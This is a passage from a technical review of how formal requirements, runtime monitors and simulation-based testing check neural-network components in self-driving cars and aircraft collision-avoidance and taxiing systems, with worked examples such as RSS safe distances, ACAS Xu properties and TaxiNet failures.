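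In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combine proof with simulation to get a stronger statistical guarantee. Their example is an emergency-braking system with radar, a laser and a camera. They assume that the radar and laser meet their manufacturers' specifications in suitable conditions, and prove that the system then measures distance accurately. This covers 35% of the scenarios, so they can spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system without the proof gave 91.55% at the same confidence.

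Even the better figure would allow one failure in about 18 cases, which is far too many for a real car. The example also has no neural network. Its "camera" is the true distance plus a little random noise. Vin and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to the simulated system. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of scenarios in the Scenic program. If children appear in 1% of the simulated scenarios but 10% of real ones, a detector that misses children will look much safer than it is.

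### ROVER: rules for a policy that regulators cannot inspect

A regulator may have to judge a system without access to its code or weights. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025; latest version March 2026) proposes a procedure for this. Regulators write safety rules in STL and weight each by importance. They record many runs of the robot and calculate four figures for each rule: the share of runs that satisfy it, the average score, the worst score and the average score of the failed runs. They then tell the designers which behaviour to improve. If the worst score is far below the failed runs' average, they recommend looking for rare but severe cases.

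Sakano and colleagues tried this on a driver in the racing game *Mario Kart* and on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. The designers changed the rewards used in training, retrained each system and recorded new runs:

| System | Rule | Runs that satisfied it before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Racing game | Return to the track within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% |
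| Racing game | Do not accelerate until a sharp turn is nearly over | 87% | 95% |
| Robot | Do not turn sharply for long | 9% | 36% |
| Robot | Reach the goal within 800 time steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot | Move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 time steps | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. The abstract gives 43.8, apparently because the text below one table lists a gain of 53 points where the table shows 27. The abstract also reports a 27% improvement on the real robot, but that figure matches the simulation result. The only results shown for the real robot are the paths it took, which were smoother after retraining.

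It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the regulators' feedback. The robot's first policy was under-trained, and the second had a few hundred more training episodes as well as new rewards. The extra training alone might have produced some of the gain, and there was no comparison group. Even after these changes, the robot broke the rule on sharp turns in 64% of runs.

The scores were less informative than the pass rates. For the rule about returning to the track, every failure scored −19 before and after retraining, probably because surface type is a code, not a quantity. Scores for different rules are also in different units, so Sakano and colleagues interpret each rule separately. However, the procedure also adds the weighted scores into one safety score, so the weights have to convert units as well as express importance. ROVER also does not search for rare failures, so it would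 work better together with falsification.

### Turning a requirement into a monitor

A runtime monitor checks a requirement while the system operates. According to Perez (2023), NASA's Ogma and Copilot tools can together turn requirements in structured English into monitors written in C that use a fixed amount of memory.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Copilot with a thermostat. The specification averages five temperature readings and turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C and off if it is above 21 °C. Copilot's compiler produces a short C program that stores five numbers and replaces the oldest at every step. When a condition becomes true, the program calls a function that an engineer has written, such as one that switches on the heating. Averaging filters out noise but delays the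 response. If the readings drop suddenly from 20 °C to 15 °C, the average falls below 18 °C only at the third low reading.

R2U2, another monitoring tool, works directly from temporal logic. Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025), in *R2U2 Playground*, use this formula as an example:

G[1,2](s₀ or s₁)

The formula requires at least one of two signals to be true at each of the next two steps. The compiler splits the formula into a tree and turns the tree into a list of instructions that load each signal, combine them with "or" and check the result over the two steps. R2U2 has run on NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2, several drones and a small satellite. Aurandt and colleagues warn that R2U2's usefulness depends heavily on correct configuration.

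Such a monitor often cannot give a result immediately. To check that the car starts braking within 0.5 seconds, a monitor that runs ten times a second determines whether a pedestrian was within the threshold five steps ago and whether the car has braked since. It cannot report a violation earlier, because the car might still brake in time. In those 0.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

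The monitor can also contain errors, and Perez points out that its failures or delays could affect other parts of the system. Scott and colleagues therefore built CopilotVerifier, which proves that each monitor's C program calls the same functions with the same values as its specification. It exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one in which the C version of the sign function returned 1 for zero instead of 0. The team has used the verifier on monitors that flew on NASA drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof does not cover functions that engineers write themselves, so a monitor could correctly call the function that applies the brakes even if that function contains an error.

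### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a Simplex architecture, the monitor can take control from the network. Zheng and colleagues describe its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between the two controllers. The simpler controller may only brake, hover or continue at low speed, as long as it keeps the system safe. A shield instead leaves the network in control and replaces individual unsafe actions, as in the highway study, where the software prevented every crash.

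The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still prevent a violation. Suppose the car must stop at least 5 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, braking starts 0.5 seconds after the switch, and the measured distance may be 1.5 metres too long. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the switching distance is:

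5 + 13.9 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 13.9²/(2 × 7) + 1.5 = 28.6 metres

A monitor that triggered only when the gap reached 5 metres would leave the car about a third of a second from a collision. The threshold also has to change with speed, since at 30 km/h it is only 16.5 metres.

A safe threshold can still trigger unnecessary emergency stops. If the network brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and aims to stop exactly 5 metres from the obstacle, the car crosses the threshold at about 30 km/h and the simple controller makes an emergency stop. To avoid this, the network would have to aim to stop about 7.5 metres away.

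When no simple formula exists, the monitor can use reachability analysis to predict where the system could go next, if the computer is fast enough. Other thresholds, such as how low a network's confidence may fall before the monitor should switch, have to come from experiments because no law of physics determines them. Zheng and colleagues stress that testing provides evidence for such a threshold but no guarantee.

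### When the monitor relies on the same perception

Suppose the network fails to detect a child 20 metres ahead. If the monitor uses the network's output, it records no obstacle and calculates an excellent score. It therefore does not switch to the simple controller, which would not brake either if it used the same output. The proof about the simple controller is still correct, but it applies only when the measured distance is at most 1.5 metres too long.

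A separate sensor helps if it fails under different conditions. The emergency-braking system of Vin and colleagues takes the median of its three distance readings. If any two are within 1.5 metres of the true distance, so is the median. With readings of 20 metres, 21 metres and "nothing there", the median is 21 metres. But if two sensors miss the child, the median is "nothing there". Using the shortest reading would prevent this, but then one faulty sensor could stop the car.

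In the simulation, the radar reports too long a distance for narrow vehicles, while the laser reports too short a distance in rain or snow. If both errors occur at once, the median is usually the camera's reading, which has no guarantee. The system then depends on the learned component again, in the conditions where a check is most needed.

A monitor can also compare reports over time. A pedestrian who was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago cannot have disappeared, so the monitor can keep her in its record for a while. This covers short gaps in detection, but it does not help when the network never detects a child.

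Another remedy is to detect images from outside the operational design domain (ODD) and stop relying on the network when they appear. This can introduce other errors. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, reduced false detections but caused most of the missed pedestrians. Its designers used it to discard detections, so its mistakes made the car less likely to brake. If an unfamiliar image made the car slow down instead, the same mistakes would cause delays rather than missed pedestrians.

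Such a detector must also raise very few false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images (an invented figure) and the camera takes ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring three rejections in a row would reduce this to about one in 28 hours if the errors were independent. However, false alarms can cluster just as missed detections do, and the car keeps moving while the monitor waits. A mild first response, such as slowing down, makes false alarms easier to tolerate and gives the monitor time to collect more images before it stops the car.

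## Evidence from automated driving

Published work on driving mostly uses formal requirements to check how a car moves among other vehicles. Much less of it checks what the car perceives, which is harder to specify.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No self-driving car can meet the obvious requirement that it never crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot escape if the cars on both sides steer into it. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, argues that the requirement therefore needs exceptions.

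*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes the weaker requirement that the car never cause a crash. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. RSS states five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver must also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

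The first rule requires a safe distance. Let vᵣ be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car needs ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The safe distance from bumper to bumper is:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response takes 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared:

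d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 − 56.25 ≈ 79 metres

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must not accelerate harder than a during the first ρ seconds. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that always responds this way never hits the front car, provided that the front car does not reverse and brakes no harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this rule in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover also used for the ABZ highway proof.

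A car can apply RSS to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone behind it. If it did, a car with one vehicle braking ahead and another closing in from behind would be required to slow down and speed up at the same time.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can also constrain a learned controller, because it restricts only the car's motion. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a Simplex architecture that uses RSS to decide when to switch controllers. The architecture returns control to the main controller only once the gap exceeds the safe distance by a margin.

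### How the parameters decide the result

Changing one assumption at a time in the 79-metre example gives these distances:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 79 m |
| The rear car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 90 m |
| The response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 103 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 135 m |
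| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 199 m |

The rear car cannot determine some of these values, such as how good the brakes ahead are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this forces a compromise. A high value of B covers more cases but makes the car drive so cautiously that it holds up traffic. They want regulators to set the values.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculate safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. The distances range from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has much better brakes, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and nothing limits the front car's braking. Hills, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes also affect the distance needed. Even on the same snowy road, one car may brake on a cleared strip while the car behind slides on ice.

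Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, such as a flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and proving a safe following distance for the worst case in each. The car must then determine which region it is in. This keeps probabilities out of the proof, but a car that misidentifies ice as dry road will still follow too closely. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

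They also found crashes that the original formula misses. Suppose both cars again travel at 30 metres per second, but now the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a negative number, implying that the cars need no gap. Yet the rear car closes in by about 1.9 metres before it becomes slower than the front car, so if the gap is smaller than that, they collide while braking. The original proof assumes that b is smaller than B, so its guarantee doesn't hold for other values. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case. Intel, which at the time owned Mobileye, the developer of RSS, employed Weast and supported the research.

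Other objections concern blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a driver departs from the prescribed response and thereby helps someone else. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no legal basis because it does not come from any national law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, a principle of tort law, but no court has to accept it.

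Some recent work uses RSS as one reference among several. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mainly uses a driver model based on a UN regulation to decide who caused a simulated conflict, with RSS as an extra check. The driver model brakes gradually, as human drivers do, whereas RSS switches between safe and unsafe.

### Scoring 1,000 simulated drives

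Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, examined whether RSS picks out more useful failures than a simple collision rule. They wrote the RSS rules for highway driving in signal temporal logic (STL) and simulated 1,000 random ten-second drives. In each, a car with a camera, radar and lidar drove along a three-lane highway while two other cars manoeuvred at random. A monitor scored every drive against RSS and against a collision-avoidance rule that no other car may come closer than a fixed distance.

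| | Met the collision requirement | Violated the collision requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met RSS | 387 | 384 | 771 |
| Violated RSS | 19 | 210 | 229 |
| Total | 406 | 594 | 1,000 |

The car violated RSS in 22.9% of drives and the collision requirement in 59.4%. In 384 drives it obeyed RSS but came too close to another car. Hekmatnejad and colleagues discard these drives as meaningless for testing the controller, because under RSS the car is not responsible. In another 19 drives, the car broke RSS but stayed clear of the other cars, so checking only the collision requirement would have missed the dangerous behaviour.

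The monitor also shows which part of RSS the car violated most severely, which is more useful to an engineer than a list of crashes. That part was a limit on sideways position or movement in 158 of the 229 violations, and the safe distance ahead in only two.

The percentages are less reliable. Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose the RSS parameters for demonstration and warn that they may be unrealistic. They set the front car's maximum braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and the rear car's minimum at 4, a case the original proof excludes. With these values, the formula requires no gap between two cars at 25 metres per second. More realistic values would probably have produced more violations.

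Some of the 384 discarded drives may also be worth re-examining. The STL version of RSS does not include the duty to avoid any crash that can be avoided, so a car could satisfy it and still hit someone whom an attentive driver would have avoided. The collision requirement also seems to contain an error. As printed, the car violates it only when it is too close to both other cars at the same moment, so a collision with just one would not count as a violation.

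Guided search for collisions raised the share of drives that violated the collision requirement to 98%. But when the search targeted RSS violations, it found them in 58 of 350 drives (16.6%), less than random sampling had found.

### German traffic law in temporal logic

Keeping a safe distance is only a small part of driving. Maierhofer and colleagues report that in Germany in 2019, keeping too little distance caused 16.1% of car accidents, mistakes about priority caused 17.6%, and turning, reversing and similar manoeuvres caused 18.9%. Traffic law also covers these situations, but its terms are often vague.

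In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) precisely defined "maintaining safe distance", a vague term in traffic rules. They first wrote the rules abstractly in the theorem prover Isabelle, then replaced each vague term with a definition whose correctness Isabelle could check. Isabelle also generated code for a monitor.

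Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, present nine rules for German motorways. Their sources are the German traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first rewrite each rule in precise prose, so that lawyers can check it before anyone turns it into logic. In simplified form, the safe-distance rule is:

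G(another car is ahead in the same lane ∧ it did not cut in during the last t seconds ⟹ the distance is safe)

If another vehicle cuts in, the driver has t seconds under the rules to restore the gap. The researchers evaluated these rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, which shows that a program can apply them to real traffic.

Formalising a traffic law can replace its vague terms with thresholds. The law forbids sudden braking without good reason, and the formal rule treats braking as unnecessary unless it is gentle enough or the car ahead is too close. A driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty motorway seems to violate the rule as written. A court would recognise the deer as a good reason, but the formula includes only the reasons written into it.

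The intersection rules of Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cover traffic lights, signs and priority. They leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trains and signals from police officers, and they assume that nothing blocks the car's view. These exclusions make the rules manageable but omit many of the hazards at an intersection.

### LawBreaker and Baidu Apollo

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used formalised traffic law to test Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Of the 60 Chinese traffic rules they examined, their STL-based language could express 57 and their simulator could test 24. One of the three rules they could not express requires drivers to obey ferry staff, and the other two concern priority on mountain roads. Most of the untestable rules needed something the simulator's maps lacked, such as a railway crossing. The simulator could not test any of the 12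 highway rules.

The tool derives the different ways to break each rule and searches for a scenario that produces each one. Apollo 5.0 violated 12 of the 24 rules and Apollo 6.0 violated 14. In total, 173 tests caused accidents, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. The search found more kinds of violation than random testing in all six comparisons, but its average advantage was at most five out of 82 possible kinds.

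Sun and colleagues attribute the later version's more aggressive driving to its use of deep learning for decisions. Version 5.0 used only conventional code for these. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared two complete versions of Apollo, so other changes may have contributed. The tests did not evaluate learned perception, because the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of all objects.

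Some of the violations may also come from the formulas. In the English translation, Article 38 allows vehicles to pass at a green light and those already past the stop line to continue at a yellow light. The formulas instead require the car to be moving within two time steps, so a car that waits at a green light can violate a formula without breaking the article.

Another formula requires the car to stop if the light is yellow and the stop line is less than 3.5 metres ahead, whatever the car's speed. At 50 km/h, even a car that brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared needs nearly 14 metres to stop. If the light turns yellow when a car at that speed is 3 metres from the line, the car can obey the formula only by stopping in the junction.

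### Requirements on what the car perceives

Ordinary temporal logic has no convenient way to follow one detected object from frame to frame. In a logic that can do so, an engineer could write:

*Whenever the detector reports a cyclist with at least 70% confidence, it shall report the same object as a cyclist, with at least 60% confidence, in each of the next five frames.*

Suppose the detector reports a cyclist at 80%, then a cyclist at 75%, then a pedestrian at 65%. The third report violates the requirement. The change matters because the car may predict that a cyclist will ride on and that a pedestrian will stop or turn. A monitor can check the requirement on any recorded drive without anyone labeling the images first.

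However, a detector that never reports the cyclist satisfies the requirement. To find missed objects, the monitor needs a record of which objects were actually present. Fainekos gives an example of such a requirement that also covers the consequences: if the localisation error is large within the next second and the car fails to detect a visible object, the car must not crash within the next five seconds.

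A drive violates this requirement only if it includes a position error, a missed object and a crash. A search for violations therefore leaves out the many missed objects that do no harm. It also leaves out crashes in which perception worked well, so engineers need another requirement for those.

### A parking controller checked with Marabou

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues checked a network that parks a simulated car and succeeds in 96% of attempts. Five times a second, the network takes in 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel. The researchers chose three moments when other cars were close and defined two dangerous actions for each, such as accelerating hard to the left. According to Marabou, an open-source network verifier,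 the network took none of the six actions.

Each query fixed the inputs at the values recorded at one moment, so running the network once would have given the same answer. The results therefore do not prove anything about a range of situations. Bellotti and colleagues list checking ranges of inputs as future work.

Their definitions of dangerous actions also have a gap. When another car is behind, one query covers reversing with a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5, and the other covers 0.75 and above. A network that reversed into the car at 0.6 would pass both queries.

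The researchers then added random noise to the lidar signal and repeated each test 1,000 times. In one test, the network chose the dangerous action in 11% of cases. With more noise, the car increasingly stayed where it was, which would give a driver time to take over. Bellotti and colleagues think the penalties for collisions during training taught the network to move only when it is safe. But the noise also pushed the inputs outside the range used in training, and results from three situations are weak evidence that the network would be as cautious elsewhere.

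### End-to-end driving systems

An end-to-end driving system uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path. Some recent systems build this network on a model trained on both language and images. An end-to-end system need not produce an intermediate report like "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead", so a perception contract or a SpecTRM-RL table may have nothing to apply to. RSS and traffic-law formulas still apply because they concern the car's motion, but a monitor that checks them on the road needs its own way of measuring where other road users are.

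Researchers often score automated driving systems much more leniently than formal requirements would. *SafeDrive* (2026) describes the driving score of Bench2Drive, a benchmark for end-to-end systems. The score for a route is the share that the car completes, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light or driving too slowly. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50%, while one that finishes but runs a red light and drives too slowly scores 49%. The benchmark also has a separate success rate, but anyone who ranks systems by driving score accepts that avoiding other infractions can make up for hitting a pedestrian.

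A car can also score well without responding to other road users, because imitating typical human paths may be enough to avoid most collisions. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) argues that a score is evidence of defensive driving only if it can at least distinguish systems that observe other road users from systems that do not. Even a score that meets this condition does not show that a car anticipates hazards.

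*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that needs no access to the inside of the network. The system plans one path with a pedestrian in the scene and another without her. If the second path would come too close to where she stood, the system ought to react to her, and the test measures how much safer the first path is. The result is a number between −1 and 1. To judge how urgent a reaction was, the test calculates the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres short of her. With v for the speed and d for the distance, this is:

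v²/2(d − 2)

For a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 24.9 metres away, the formula gives 4.2 metres per second squared. This test compares two outputs of the same network, as Hu and colleagues' requirement for altered images does, but here the output should change. A good result shows that the network responds to the pedestrian, but the car may still brake too late.

### What deployed services add

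Mobileye and Nvidia have published formal models of safe driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the Safety Force Field respectively. Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. These models define how a car should behave, but they don't show how often cars in commercial service have complied.

Incidents on public roads can show which situations requirements must cover. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo driverless taxis drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo said that the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It had already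 recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June after earlier failures to recognise ramp closures and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Neither report identifies the requirements that Waymo's software had to meet, but the published rules show how easily a specification can omit a closed lane. A car that drives along an empty closed lane keeps a safe distance from every other vehicle, so it satisfies the RSS distance rule. None of the nine German motorway rules mentions a closure either. An engineer could add one:

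G(the lane ahead is closed ⟹ the car does not enter it)

This rule can conflict with another of the nine, which forbids stopping on the motorway except in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle. If roadworks close every lane, the first car to arrive has no stationary vehicle to stop behind, so it must break one of the two rules. A realizability check could find this conflict before anyone drove the car. The engineer would still have to define "closed", which might mean a row of cones, a sign, a parked truck with a flashing arrow or a worker waving traffic away. The car would have to recognise all of these.

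## Evidence from aerospace

Some aircraft functions don't require engineers to define what a camera sees, because their inputs are already numbers such as distance and speed. One is ACAS Xu, which gives an unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It belongs to a family of collision-avoidance systems newer than TCAS.

### ACAS Xu: 45 networks in place of a table

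ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried that certified avionics would not have enough memory for it. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, 45 small neural networks trained to imitate the table need less than 3 megabytes. The advice depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder, in feet |
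| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| ψ | The intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
| τ | Seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | The previous advice |

The last two variables select one of the 45 networks, and the other five are that network's inputs. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs a score for each possible piece of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

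Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, the third requires that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network shall not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ score(clear) > the lowest score of the four turns

The results of their verifier, Reluplex, included:

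| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 of 45 networks in 110 hours; no answer for the other four |
| 2. For a similar intruder, "clear" is never the worst advice | Violated by 35 of 36 networks |
| 3. The property above | Proved for all 42 networks checked, in 8 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked |
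| 8. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | Violated by the one network checked |

Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. This means the requirement was wrong. For property 8, the network's output differed from the table's on the input the verifier found, so the network was wrong and needed retraining.

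The table made the second decision easy, because engineers could look up the intended advice for any encounter. Most learned components have no such reference. If a verifier finds an unusual image in which a pedestrian detector detects no one, a person has to decide whether the image shows a pedestrian.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Reluplex took 50 hours to check one network against property 6, which requires "clear" when the intruder is far enough away. In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per query, and three tools settled all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Checking property 6 is therefore at least 1,500 times faster, although newer hardware accounts for some of the gain. MathWorks' tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) now shows users of a commercial toolbox how to check the same properties.

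The 47 counterexamples do not amount to 47 defects, because the competition applies the first four properties to every network, including 15 property-network combinations that Katz and colleagues deliberately left out, and still includes property 2. The competition measures how well the tools work, so nobody has had to correct the requirements.

### Collisions that the properties allowed

Property 3 does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision, because the advice to turn, though correct, comes far too late. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. Researchers on ACAS Xu define a near mid-air collision as any encounter at the same altitude in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. Safety therefore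 depends on advice given much earlier.

Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* to find out whether the earlier advice is good enough. They assumed conditions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

They worked backwards from collisions:

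1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, speeds and angles to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep only the points where it gives the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no points remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, which is outside the system's range.
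5. If a path reaches that distance, replay it without rounding. If the replay does not end in a collision, use a finer grid.

Because of the rounding, the method only has to run the networks, not analyze their layers. It usually found a collision in the original, unrounded system within a minute.

In one encounter, the aircraft is slow and the intruder fast. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this. Another case is more worrying because there would have been no collision without ACAS Xu. The intruder is catching up from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network advises a turn back into it.

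A third collision ended a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advice changed from weak left to strong right, just as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Both values mean that the intruder is directly behind, so its direction had hardly changed, but the network received a very different number. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

The ten properties could not exclude these collisions, because each describes a single output of a single network, not how far the aircraft moves after a turn or what the next network will advise a second later. Some cover only a small part of the operating range. Property 3, for example, applies only when the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, while many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft. Proving Property 3 over wider ranges would still show only that the network advises a turn, and in the second encounter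 the turn caused the collision.

Such cases would have been hard to find by random testing. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters. With the vertical separation shrinking during the encounter, they found one in about 21 million. The simulations drew speeds and directions uniformly instead of from real traffic, so these figures are not accident rates.

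Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it covers only speeds above about 1,100 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. The proof does not apply to the original networks unless the manufacturer adds the same rounding to the product. Bak and Tran suggest adding it because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table, and a program can check every entry.

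The study tested only the networks, so it does not show whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters. If the table would have failed, a network that copied it perfectly would also be unsafe. A reference function shows what the designers intended, but somebody still has to validate that intent.

### TaxiNet: staying on the centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventionally programmed controller uses these estimates to steer.

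Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI and Scenic, the falsification tools described earlier. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many tests started up to 8 metres away, the researchers used a weaker version, in which c is the distance from the centreline:

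F[0,10] G(|c| ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft must come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second test ends. The tests ran in a flight simulator and varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway entirely. Boeing had not told the testers which images it had used for training, so they had to work out the causes from the results:

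- **Early morning.** Performance was consistently poor in dim light.
- **A crossing runway.** About 1,450 metres along, another runway interrupts the markings, and the aircraft veered off.
- **Shadows.** Performance was erratic on clear afternoons but not on cloudy ones. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

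They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network had caused all of those failures.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network without using more images than before:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
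| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra emphasis on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version was less accurate on the rest of the runway and still typically strayed several metres at the crossing. In another experiment, the researchers trained the 82% version further with additional images of the crossing. The rate fell to 73%, even though the images addressed a known weakness.

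Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment. The study is still good evidence for the method, because the pattern of scores led to causes that an engineer could test.

### Replacing the camera with probabilities

A simulator can show that TaxiNet fails, but not how likely it is to fail over every possible sequence of errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated that probability with a model checker in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They used requirements from their industrial partner that were more lenient: the aircraft shall never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, where it would leave the taxiway, and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

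They removed the camera and the network from the model and substituted a table of how often the network is wrong. To build it, they ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and sorted its estimates into a few categories. For the direction in which the aircraft points, the result was:

| True direction | Network reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
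| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

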